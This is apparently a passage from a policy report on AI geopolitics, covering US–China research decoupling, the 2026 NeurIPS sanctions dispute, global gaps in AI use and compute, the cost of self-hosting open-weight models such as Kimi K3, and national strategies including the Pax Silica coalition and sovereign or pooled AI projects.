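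Funding agencies have also reduced support for research with China. British public grants for joint research fell from £112 million in 2016 to £400,000 in 2022, according to ASPI. Australian Research Council funding for projects with collaborators in China fell from A$90 million in 2019 to A$33 million in 2024.

China also restricts movement. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that people doing strategically important AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. Reuters could not immediately verify this (Ghosh, 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*). In March 2025 Beijing had reportedly advised AI executives against visiting the United States, fearing data leaks, technology theft and poaching (The Decoder, *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*). Investment rules in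 force since July 2026 also restrict sending technical staff abroad (Australian Institute of International Affairs, *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*).

### The NeurIPS dispute

NeurIPS holds its main 2026 meeting in Sydney, but the foundation that runs it is based in California and must obey American sanctions law. On 23 March the foundation published a handbook that barred papers from sanctioned institutions. The handbook linked to a US Treasury search tool that covered many more organisations than the law required the foundation to exclude, including Huawei and SenseTime. Four days later, NeurIPS (2026) apologised, blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers and replaced the link with one to a narrower list.

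By then the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, had announced a boycott and withdrawn travel funding. Even after the apology, it said it would not count papers at the 2026 conference when assessing scientists' achievements. A Chinese researcher who had helped run earlier conferences told The Wire China that many colleagues would stay away for fear of seeming "politically incorrect". Chinese scientific bodies also began asking the organisers of domestic AI conferences how their events could compete better.

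The boycott was partial, since NeurIPS still lists people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group on its organising committee. But a mistake that lasted only four days gave Chinese institutions a reason to build alternatives.

Governments can limit how far sanctions restrict scholarship. In 2004 the US Treasury reversed a ruling that would have required journals to seek permission to edit papers from embargoed countries such as Iran and Cuba, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026). A similarly clear exemption for conferences would make organisers less likely to exclude people out of caution.

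### Secrecy inside companies

Companies now build nearly all leading models and often keep their methods to themselves. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, 87 came from industry alone and one from academia. Most of the 95 were released without training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, training data size or training time for several of their largest systems.

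State policy and commercial secrecy affect different people. A visa rule aimed at China makes it harder for a Tsinghua student to work at Stanford, but it doesn't affect a student from Oxford. When OpenAI withholds a training method, researchers at all three universities go without it. American companies' secrecy therefore cannot explain why Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States in research while China moved away. Politics and China's own growth explain this better. Training code, however, was often missing even before the chip controls, so commercial competition explains its absence better than politics does. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have meanwhile published methods and weights.

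At the frontier, commercial secrecy and national rivalry increasingly overlap. China's reported travel limits use state power to protect company secrets, and American developers hide their models' full reasoning partly to stop Chinese rivals from copying it. Studies of joint papers miss most of this because their databases don't include unpublished methods. Leading laboratories could therefore share much less knowledge with each other without changing the figures.

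### Security against lost knowledge

The case for separation is strongest where research involves military partners or unpublished know-how. In 2018 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute documented Australian universities working with the Chinese military, often through seemingly civilian universities and with Australian government grants. Researchers also carry knowledge that isn't in papers, such as which research questions are worth pursuing. Yang Zhilin completed a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University before returning to China, where he founded Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, in 2023.

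But driving Chinese researchers out of the United States sends that knowledge to China. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, seven of the 11 researchers it named as joining were born in China, according to *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025). American laboratories could replace such people only with much more investment in training or recruitment elsewhere. *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026) finds limited evidence of investment on that scale.

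Ending joint projects also does little to protect published research, which Chinese scientists already read closely. Americans may lose more, since they cite so little Chinese work and a Chinese co-author is one way to learn about it. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2024) found that joint papers have more impact than papers either country produces without the other. Part of this advantage may come from strong researchers finding foreign partners more easily, and from papers with authors in two countries having two groups of colleagues likely to cite them. The finding supports the claim that separation leads to fewer discoveries, but it cannot show how many are lost.

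The loss may be greater for safety research, where each side benefits if the other's systems fail less often. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026) cites a Stanford count of 812 Chinese papers on responsible AI in 2025 and 394 American ones. The category is broad, and the number of papers is a weak guide to their quality. Still, if American researchers overlook Chinese work here as they do in other sciences, they could miss a large share of the field's findings. A test that shows when a model is deceiving its users is useful in both countries, and sharing it gives away far less than sharing a method for training a stronger model. Some safety papers explain how to break a model's safeguards, so publication sometimes has to wait until developers fix the flaw.

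## Who can use advanced AI today, and what keeps the others out?

Anyone with a good internet connection can download most AI papers and many models. Yet fewer than one in five working-age people used generative AI (programs that produce text, images or code) in the second quarter of 2026. The gaps between countries are larger for data centres than for everyday use, and larger still for frontier models. Poverty causes more of these gaps than rivalry between states does.

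### Who uses AI

Microsoft publishes the widest comparison, an estimate of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. The company starts with anonymous usage records from its own products and adjusts them for each country's mix of devices, internet access and population, according to its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) reports that the latest edition covers 147 economies.

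| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| January to March 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |
| April to June 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) gives the world figures for the first two periods, and IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives the last row. The regional figures for early 2026 come from Arab News' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). Those for 2025 are calculated from the changes that Arab News and Digital Today report.

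The gap grew by two percentage points, but use grew at nearly the same rate in both groups, by about 17% in the North and 15% in the South. Real growth was probably faster, because the first row covers six months and the others only three, and a longer period counts more occasional users. The estimates also depend on how much use Microsoft can observe in each country. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns of greater uncertainty for Russia, Iran and parts of China.

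A country can use AI heavily without building frontier models. The United Arab Emirates, at more than 70%, and Singapore, at 64.3%, lead Microsoft's ranking of AI use. The United States is 21st, at 33%.

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) finds a much wider gap for ChatGPT alone. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted it, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. Since these are shares of internet users, a lack of internet access cannot explain the difference. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, which probably lowers the upper-middle-income figure.

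Anthropic scores countries on their use of its Claude chatbot relative to their working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use per working-age person. In September 2025 Anthropic reported scores of 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada, 0.36 for Indonesia, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. A country with a large population can rank high in total use despite a low score. India was among the five countries with the most Claude use overall in a sample of a million conversations from November 2025, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide*.

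Anthropic found that, across countries, 1% more income per person goes with 0.7% more Claude use per person. At that rate, a country with a tenth of another's income per person would use Claude about a fifth as much per person. Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reanalysed the company's data and found that income does not explain the differences among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. Income may therefore explain much of the difference in use between Switzerland and Malawi but little of the difference between Brazil and Indonesia.

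Businesses in some poorer countries have caught up quickly. The World Bank asked formal firms with at least five employees when they had first used AI. In Kenya and Nigeria, under 5% were using it in 2022 and about 40% in 2025, roughly the American rate. But the survey leaves out informal businesses, where most Kenyans and Nigerians work, and counts a firm that occasionally uses AI to summarise a document the same as one that has reorganised its work around AI.

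### Who hosts and builds it

Far fewer countries have the chips to run AI at scale. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, who also carried out the census behind the terms "Compute North" and "Compute South", separate three aspects of control: how much AI computing power is on a country's territory, the nationality of the data centres' owners, and the nationality of the chip suppliers. They studied nine cloud companies with about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* summarises their findings that the computing power is in a few regions, a handful of cloud companies built it, and nearly all of it uses one company's chips.

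By these measures, a data centre in São Paulo that Amazon owns and fills with Nvidia chips counts as Brazilian in location but American in ownership and hardware. The study covers only public clouds, so it leaves out machines that companies and governments reserve for their own use. It is a better guide to what a start-up can rent than to a country's total capacity.

Sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's people but 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*. Only 5% of the region's data centres are ready for AI.

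Frontier models are beyond nearly every country's budget. The World Bank projects that five American companies will invest about $775 billion in 2026, more than Argentina's annual output. Some developers outside the leading two countries do train smaller models from scratch, including Sarvam AI in India, the makers of the Falcon models in the United Arab Emirates, and the African company Lelapa AI, which trained InkubaLM in five African languages. The developers of Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia adapted open models instead, which is cheaper.

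### Barriers that would remain without rivalry

Claude is available in Nigeria and India, and no export control prevents people there from using it. The two countries' low scores on Anthropic's index therefore point to obstacles that have little to do with US or Chinese policy.

The most basic barrier is a lack of electricity and internet access. About 900 million people in sub-Saharan Africa, roughly three in five, are offline. In the region's rural schools, nearly a third lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack a dependable connection, according to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026). Some services reach people without internet access through voice calls or text messages on basic phones, which are much more common than smartphones in poor countries.

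Price matters more for advanced work than for simple questions. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists the model's API price as $2 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $10 per million of output. A 1,000-token question with an equally long answer therefore costs 1.2 cents, which someone living on $3 a day could occasionally afford. But Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* puts the average cost of a task in its demanding test suite at $2.11, which is most of that person's daily income and a few minutes' pay for an American programmer.

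Language adds to both problems. Models learn mainly from text in a few languages, especially English, and tend to be less accurate in others. They also often split text in less common languages into more tokens, so the same question costs more to ask. The gap is closing for languages with many paying users. Twelve of the 15 fastest-growing markets in Microsoft's report for early 2026 are in Asia, and Digital Today lists better performance in Asian languages among the reasons. Speakers of smaller languages may wait longer because they offer developers less revenue. However, SEA-LION sometimes outperforms the largest global models in Southeast Asian languages.

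Even a fluent model can give advice that does not suit local conditions. The World Bank reports that an AI tool in Nigeria, trained on data from rich countries, recommended far too many laboratory tests. Another tool, used to screen for a diabetic eye disease, rejected more than 20% of nurses' photographs because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images. Correcting such errors requires local data and people who know how to use them.

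A lack of skills limits AI use among individuals, firms and governments. In sub-Saharan Africa, 89% of ten-year-olds cannot read and understand a simple text, which limits how much a text chatbot can help them. Firms in the World Bank's survey most often gave lack of knowledge and high cost as reasons for not adopting AI. Governments in developing countries cite limited skills and poor connectivity as obstacles to using AI in front-line services, and poor data as an obstacle in back-office work.

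Payment is a smaller obstacle, but it can shut out a capable programmer completely. API providers usually bill in dollars to an international card, which many people in poor countries do not have. Local resellers and mobile payments could solve this without any change in foreign policy.

### Barriers that rivalry creates or worsens

Legal availability depends partly on politics. Company bans and China's own rules keep American chatbots out of China, but people there can still use strong domestic models, so the main effect is to narrow their choice. Iranians, whom Anthropic also refuses to serve, have fewer domestic alternatives, although they can download open-weight models if they have the hardware to run them.

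Controls on chips, such as the abandoned Diffusion Rule, matter mainly to countries that can afford large data centres. In most of Africa, removing every American chip control would not fix the shortage of money and electricity.

Restrictions on the strongest models, such as Project Glasswing's limited membership and the June shutdown of Fable 5, affect rich countries as well. They matter most to security teams, research laboratories and others who need the newest abilities, and less to someone who wants help with a letter and can use an older model.

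### What free weights do not provide

An organisation can download Kimi K3 for free, but it still has to pay for the hardware to run it. The model's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes when each is stored in 4 bits (half a byte). Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone would need ten chips (1,400 ÷ 141 = 9.9).

In practice they need more. The developers kept some parts of the model at higher precision, and the real file is 1,561 gigabytes, according to Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026). That raises the minimum to 12 chips. The usual way of dividing the model among chips also requires an even split, which is possible with 8, 16 or 32 chips but not with 12. A user who posted results on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page therefore ran it on 16 H200s. The weights filled about 103 gigabytes of each chip, and much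 of the rest went to working memory. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*.

Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran Kimi K3 on 32 of Nvidia's older H100 chips for $64 an hour. This was a "spot" price, for spare capacity that the company can take back at any time. Eight of the newer B300s, the smallest setup in the official instructions, would have cost about $58 an hour at early November's rental prices.

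Suppose a hospital group asks 100,000 questions a month, each with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, including the model's reasoning. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, which comes to 1.8 cents per question. The table assumes a 30-day month, with rented chips billed around the clock at Hyperstack's price of $2 per chip per hour.

| Option | Memory for the weights | Monthly cost |
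|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 on 32 rented H100s | 1,561 GB | $46,080 |
| Kimi K3 through Moonshot's API | None | $1,800 |
| A 30-billion-parameter model on one rented H100 | 15 GB | $1,440 |
| A 4-billion-parameter model on a laptop the group already owns | 2 GB | Electricity |

Hosting Kimi K3 privately costs about 26 times as much as the API. The hospital group would need to ask about 2.6 million questions a month before renting the chips became cheaper than the API, and the chips would have to produce almost 1,000 tokens a second day and night. The user with 16 H200s measured 147 tokens a second with 54 requests running at once. That figure was still rising, and better chips and settings would improve it. But few single organisations have enough demand to keep such a cluster busy, whereas a hosting company with thousands of customers does.

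For most users, the benefit of large open-weight models is a choice of hosting companies. A customer who has a dispute with one can move to another that runs the same model. Paying for a private copy makes sense mainly for organisations that cannot send their data elsewhere or cannot risk losing the service.

A small model saves the most money when it runs on a machine the user already has, and on a laptop or phone it can also work offline. Running one on a rented H100 costs nearly as much as using the API for Kimi K3, a far more capable model, although a clinic that rented the chip for only 220 working hours a month would pay less, at $440. Small models contain less knowledge and make more mistakes on unfamiliar questions, so they suit narrow tasks.

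A cheap AI tool can help people who don't have a computer. Rori, a mathematics tutor in Ghana, works by text message on basic phones and weak networks. The World Bank reports that pupils who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly a year of learning, at about $5 per pupil. Such strong evidence is rare, and in health care, the World Bank found that only 0.2% of articles on AI measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

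### Will AI widen the gap between countries?

The World Bank thinks AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. It also warns that their gap with richer countries could widen unless governments improve electricity, internet access, skills and institutions.

The speed of adoption supports the hopeful forecast. Developing countries took six years longer than rich ones to get 3% of their people onto the internet, but only five months longer to reach the same share with ChatGPT. The ChatGPT figure is based on devices and internet addresses, so it counts some people more than once, and 3% is a small share. Still, the drop from six years to five months is too large for double counting to explain.

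Prices are falling. Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived about three months after Kimi K3, scored higher and cost a third less per token. The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate a larger share of jobs in high-income countries (14.2%) than in developing ones (4.5%). The shares of jobs in which it could make workers noticeably more productive are closer, at 18.7% and 16.2%. These figures describe what AI could do to the tasks in each job, but employers in poor countries may be slower to make those changes.

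AI could widen the economic gap between rich and poor countries because they use it at different rates. About 23% of formal firms in India use some form of AI, compared with 43% in the United States, and the difference is larger for advanced uses. If exposure and adoption stay at current levels, the World Bank expects much smaller productivity gains in developing economies than in rich ones. Past technologies followed a similar pattern. Factories gained little from electricity until they redesigned their layouts, which firms with money and skilled managers could do sooner.

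AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could widen the gap in access to advanced AI. An agent may use hundreds of times as many tokens as a chatbot answering a question, so the cost of the most productive uses can rise even as the price per token falls. An American company might give every engineer several agents, while a Kenyan competitor pays the same dollar price out of much lower revenue. The gap between countries is therefore likely to narrow faster for basic use than for advanced use. In sub-Saharan Africa, even basic use will soon stop spreading if three in five people remain offline.

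Anthropic (2026) found that use of Claude for coursework is highest in the countries with the lowest income per person. If those students learn more, they could in time supply the skills their countries lack, but the World Bank reports early signs that students let AI do some of their thinking.

Developers in poorer countries also depend on recent open models that they can adapt. The World Bank finds that the share of notable new models released openly has fallen steadily since 2020. If Chinese companies also stop releasing their largest models openly, these developers will have to build on ageing versions.

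## What can countries other than the United States and China do to secure access?

A country that cannot train a frontier model still has some choice about whom it depends on and for what. Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor in Beijing, predicted in 2018 that some countries would have to become a "vassal state" of the United States or China to get AI. Chavez (2023), in *Vassals vs. Rivals*, thought this prediction too bleak for countries like France, India and the United Arab Emirates, which were already funding models and computing centres. He took the danger more seriously for poorer countries, which would have to start as customers.

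| Course | Typical cost | Who could interrupt it | What it secures |
|---|---|---|---|
| American services and chips | Low for API access, billions of dollars for large data centres | American companies and the US government | The strongest models and chips, while Washington allows it |
| Chinese services | Low | Chinese companies and the Chinese government | Cheap models close to the frontier |
| Open weights hosted at home | Free weights, but about $46,000 a month in rented chips for Kimi K3 | Nobody, if the country owns the machines | Continuity and privacy, with a model that ages |
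| National models | Tens of millions of dollars or more | Chip suppliers | Skills and better coverage of local languages |
| Projects pooled with other countries | Billions of dollars, shared | Chip suppliers and fellow members | Possibly a model near the frontier |

Most governments that can afford to combine these approaches do so. This costs more because the country pays for backup capacity it may rarely use, but no single foreign government can cut off all its access.

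### The American offer

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program, which carries out the Action Plan's idea of selling complete AI packages abroad. Groups of companies propose a package for a particular country or region. Each package must include chips and data-centre equipment, data systems, models, security measures and applications for fields such as farming or health care. The companies must also state who will build, own and run the data centres. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, loan guarantees and other federal financing. Companies must still obtain any export licences the law requires for the chips.

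For a country with little infrastructure, such a package saves years of separate negotiations, and American public money lowers the cost of borrowing. But every layer comes from the same country, so one government could interrupt all of them. Switching also gets harder once hospitals and ministries have built their software around one supplier's services.

Pax Silica is the diplomatic side of the offer. The State Department launched the coalition in December 2025 to secure the minerals, energy, chips and data centres that AI needs, and to rely less on China for them. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who designed it, said in remarks published by the Hudson Institute that the United States must make American-led systems "the global default". He also complained that America's opponents were using dependency "as a leash".

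Pax Silica's members contribute different resources. Helberg valued Norway for its minerals and its sovereign wealth fund, the world's largest, according to Semafor's *US to announce Norway’s inclusion in Pax Silica group*. The Philippines, which has nickel and copper, lent the State Department land for two years for a manufacturing hub. Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* that the planned site covers about 3,000 football fields and that tens of thousands of Filipinos have protested against it.

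### Who has signed what

Reports give anything from seven to 35 signatories, mainly because Pax Silica has produced three separate texts.

| Text | First signed | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | 12 December 2025 | 7 at launch, 25 by August 2026 |
| Statement on AI opportunity | 25 June 2026 | 35 |
| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November 2026 | 10 |

The seven signatories at the launch were Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). Elcano Royal Institute's early analysis, *Pax Silica*, also counted the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates as founders, but they signed later. Ten more signatories joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to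 24. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counted 25 by August. Counts still differ slightly because some lists treat the European Union as a country and some include Taiwan, which Elcano describes as a guest.

Governments could also sign the statement on AI opportunity without becoming full members of Pax Silica. Estonia signed it and joined only as an observer, according to the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026).

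The United States and nine Pax Silica participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, according to a State Department release carried by Targeted News Service. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists the nine as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Some reports also mention Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission, but officials expected those four to sign the following week, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*.

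These texts oblige signatories to do little. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *MDDI Statement on Singapore’s Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) calls the first declaration non-binding, and the European Commission has said the same. The declaration's verbs are "affirm", "encourage" and "intend". Its most important commitment on access is that signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to all the technology shaping the AI economy. The *Pax Silica Declaration* lists frontier models among that technology, but it sets no deadline and names no body to which a partner denied access could complain.

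Signatories of the June statement commit to policies that favour growth over strict rules on AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Estonia, which has to apply the AI Act as a member of the European Union, could sign only because the statement has no legal force.

The San Francisco Declaration covers security in more detail. It calls for protecting sensitive technologies, including materials and know-how as well as finished goods, and critical infrastructure, including ports, power grids and digital platforms. It asks signatories to enforce their own protective laws more strictly and proposes five working groups. But *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 观察者网, notes that the declaration has produced no common list of controlled technologies and no binding joint limits on exports to China. Some European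 governments worry that the declaration's broad wording could limit their freedom to set their own technology rules.

### What signing has secured

Membership of Pax Silica made little visible difference either time the promise of access was tested in 2026. When Anthropic's two strongest models went offline in June, users in Britain, Japan and South Korea lost them along with everyone else, although their governments had been among the first to sign the Pax Silica declaration. The European Commission signed on 25 June, while the models were still unavailable in Europe. Fable 5 returned on 1 July for users worldwide, whether or not their governments had joined.

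The second test concerned chips. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. Four days later, the new American chip rule placed Singapore, a founding member of the coalition, among the countries that generally need a licence, along with Indonesia and Brazil.

Membership may still help in less visible ways, such as quicker licence decisions or a warning before the next restriction. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean lists the usual criticisms, including that the initiative is unfocused and leaves out Canada and Mexico, but considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind. Some partners hope to sell AI technology as well as buy it. A joint statement published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs mentions exploring joint exports to other countries.

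The June cutoff seems to have strengthened plans that governments already had. The European Commission adopted its Technological Sovereignty Package, which includes a new law to support chipmaking, shortly before it joined Pax Silica, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Such a package takes many months to prepare, so a directive issued on 12 June cannot have caused it. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments would join Pax Silica and use American systems where they could, and "build around what we can't". Bhadelia had an interest in saying this because Cohere sells such alternatives. There is little public evidence so far that any government changed its budget because of the cutoff.

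### China's offer

China objects to the coalition itself. On 16 November its foreign ministry repeated that AI belongs to all humanity and that countries should not form exclusive groups around it. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, adds that cutting China out of supply chains would raise costs, slow development and deprive other countries' companies of a large market. The cost argument is sound because a buyer who rules out the cheapest supplier usually pays more. But the article does not mention that China has restricted exports of rare earths, which is one reason governments want other suppliers.

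China's main offer is its open-weight models, which a country can use without joining anything. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme released a version of its SEA-LION model built on Alibaba's Qwen, after using American models for earlier versions. Chinese companies also sell services abroad. Alibaba runs data centres in places including Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Dubai. Huawei sells cloud services and has offered its AI chips to buyers in South-East Asia and the Gulf. China has also proposed an international AI cooperation organisation.

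Hardware is the weak part of this offer. Huawei produces only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does, and many customers in China are waiting for its chips. The US Commerce Department also warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate American export controls.

About a week later, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would run a national AI system on Huawei chips, with 3,000 in place by 2026. Her office withdrew the statement the next day, which showed how sensitive the matter was. That July, Malaysia began requiring permits for the re-export of American AI chips, as Washington wanted. Malaysia still came under the American licence requirement of November 2026, which exempts qualifying American companies but not their Malaysian competitors.

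Chinese models may also become harder to get. CNAS published an analysis titled *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* in October 2026, and China's draft export rules from the same month would let officials refuse licences for open releases of the largest models. A government that relies on Chinese weights should therefore download the models it needs and check that it can run them.

### India, Europe and the Emirates

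India has tried more ways of securing access than most countries. In 2024 it approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme with a budget of about $1.25 billion. The programme subsidises computing for Indian companies and researchers, and by late 2025 it had more than 38,000 chips available for less than a dollar an hour each. It also lent the start-up Sarvam AI 4,096 Nvidia H100s for six months to train a national model. At the $2 an hour that Hyperstack charged for each spare H100, this would cost about $36 million.

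Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in February 2026. They handle Indian languages, and building them gave Indian engineers experience of training models from scratch, but they can't replace Fable 5 in programming or research. India therefore also uses foreign models. It decided in January 2025 to host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers, and on 20 February 2026 it joined Pax Silica, as Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) reports. So far, neither the United States nor China has made India choose between them.

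The European Union has more money and industry than India but has found it harder to act as one buyer. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five AI "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Europe's largest public machine for AI, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000. The fund is about 3% of what five American companies expect to invest in 2026, and Nvidia will probably supply most of the chips.

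Europe holds one chokepoint, ASML's chipmaking machines. Elcano argues that this gives Europe less bargaining power than it should because there is no common European chip policy. France has described Pax Silica as an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), a report in China's state-run Global Times. Germany, Greece and the Netherlands signed it anyway. A member state with a chip industry may see more to gain from working with Washington than from waiting for the others to agree.

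The United Arab Emirates tied itself most closely to American suppliers and has received the most computing power in return. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the country's leading AI company, after G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment. In 2025 the Emirates and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, a thousand times the electrical power of Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer. That November the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. The Emirates secured this approval through bilateral deals, before it joined Pax Silica.

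The Emirates kept a second source for models. In September 2025 G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Qwen. Keeping machines at home also puts them beyond the reach of foreign export controls, but neither measure protects a country from attack by its neighbours. In early 2026, according to Chatham House, Iran attacked data centres that American companies owned in the Gulf.

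### Is sovereign AI just a label?

Critics of sovereign AI say that governments often buy foreign chips and put a national label on them. For example, a government research centre in the Emirates trained Falcon, the country's first well-known model, on Amazon's cloud in 2023, as Chavez notes, so an American company could have stopped the work at any time. Chatham House uses the term "sovereignty-washing" for a related practice, in which a large foreign provider sets up a separate legal entity and presents its usual service as local. Nvidia, one of the companies these countries are trying to depend on less, has promoted sovereign AI to governments around the world and in August 2025 expected more than $20 billion in revenue from it that year.

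Sovereignty also has drawbacks for users. Chatham House calls the extra cost of a domestic product the "sovereignty premium" and warns that customers may also get less capable tools. New systems can have security flaws that more experienced suppliers have already fixed. A hospital that has to use a weaker national model works more slowly or makes more mistakes, and its patients may have had no say in the decision to use it.

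The best reply to the critics is that even partial control limits what a foreign supplier can demand. Suppose losing an American model would cost a country $100 million a month if it had no replacement, but only $30 million if it could switch to an older open model. With that backup, the country should give up no more than $30 million a month to keep the American service. The backup can run on Nvidia chips, because installed chips keep working even if new sales stop.

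This reasoning mainly supports buying machines that a government owns and can run with its own engineers, because it can use them in a dispute. A data centre that a foreign company operates remotely would not help, even if it is in the country's capital. The backup also loses value over time. The faster the newest models improve, the further the old open model falls behind the foreign service, and the more a country loses by switching to it.

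But few countries have to match the most advanced models to benefit from AI. Chatham House distinguishes the race to build the best models from the races to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it. It expects smaller countries to do better in the last two, where "good enough" models may suffice. That argument holds for translating forms or sorting medical images, but it is less convincing for defending a power grid, where an attacker may have the newest model.

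### Pooling resources

Shared computing power is the most practical form of pooling. The European Union and more than 30 countries already pay for supercomputers, including JUPITER, through a joint body called EuroHPC, and researchers in any participating country can apply to use them. The same arrangement could suit African or South-East Asian countries that could not keep a large machine busy alone. Because people can use chips remotely, the members can put them wherever electricity is cheap and reliable.

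Choosing a site is harder politically than technically. The host gets the jobs and could cut off the others in a crisis, so members would need rules on how to divide computing time and what happens if the host breaks the agreement. They would probably also need Washington's consent. The licences would be easier to get for a site in Germany or Japan than for one in Indonesia, but Indonesia would then depend on another foreign host. A group of governments can also take years to agree on a purchase, and the chips lose much of their value in that time.

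A multinational frontier laboratory would be much more ambitious. Its supporters often cite CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments have run jointly since 1954. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposed a "CERN for AI" in 2025 and estimated that its first three years would cost €30 to 35 billion. Chip prices suggest this is the right order of magnitude. Renting 100,000 of Nvidia's B300s at the November 2026 rate of $7.19 an hour costs about $6.3 billion a year, before salaries, data or the chips needed to serve users. Ten countries splitting this equally would each pay $630 million a year.

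Several rich countries together could afford this, but they have spent far less. RAISE, the European Commission's research network inspired by CERN, started in November 2025 with €107 million.

Even with enough money, a joint laboratory would have a problem with speed. Airbus, the other common model for such a project, brought together aircraft makers from several European countries in 1970 and first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003. It had time to catch up because an airliner design sells for decades. A frontier model is out of date within months, and a laboratory whose members have to approve each large purchase or release would struggle to keep up with a company run by one chief executive.

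Keeping the model's weights secure conflicts with the purpose of the project. If every member government can hold a copy, spies have many places to steal it from. But if only the host holds the weights, the other members are back to API access, from a neighbour instead of an American company. Publishing the weights would end the argument over who controls them and help countries that paid nothing, but it would also give the model to China, criminals and the American companies it was meant to compete with.

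The two leading countries could also make the project very difficult. The United States could refuse licences for the chips, and American companies could hire the best staff, as they already do. A smaller group might avoid an early confrontation by starting from published model weights and improving them for its members' languages and public services. This would cost far less and could begin at once, but it would leave the group relying on the next Chinese or American release.

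### Sharing by the leaders

Other countries would spend the least if the leading countries and companies shared what they have. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits large enough to equal a noticeable share of the world's output. Making the promise early costs a company little, because it will probably never earn that much. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed in 2024 that a coalition of democracies get ahead in AI and then share the benefits with more and more countries in return for their support.

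Neither idea requires poorer countries to build anything, so cost and location hardly matter. Free or discounted API access could start within a week, while the windfall clause might never pay out. The security problem is manageable for a tutoring service but serious for a model that can break into computer networks.

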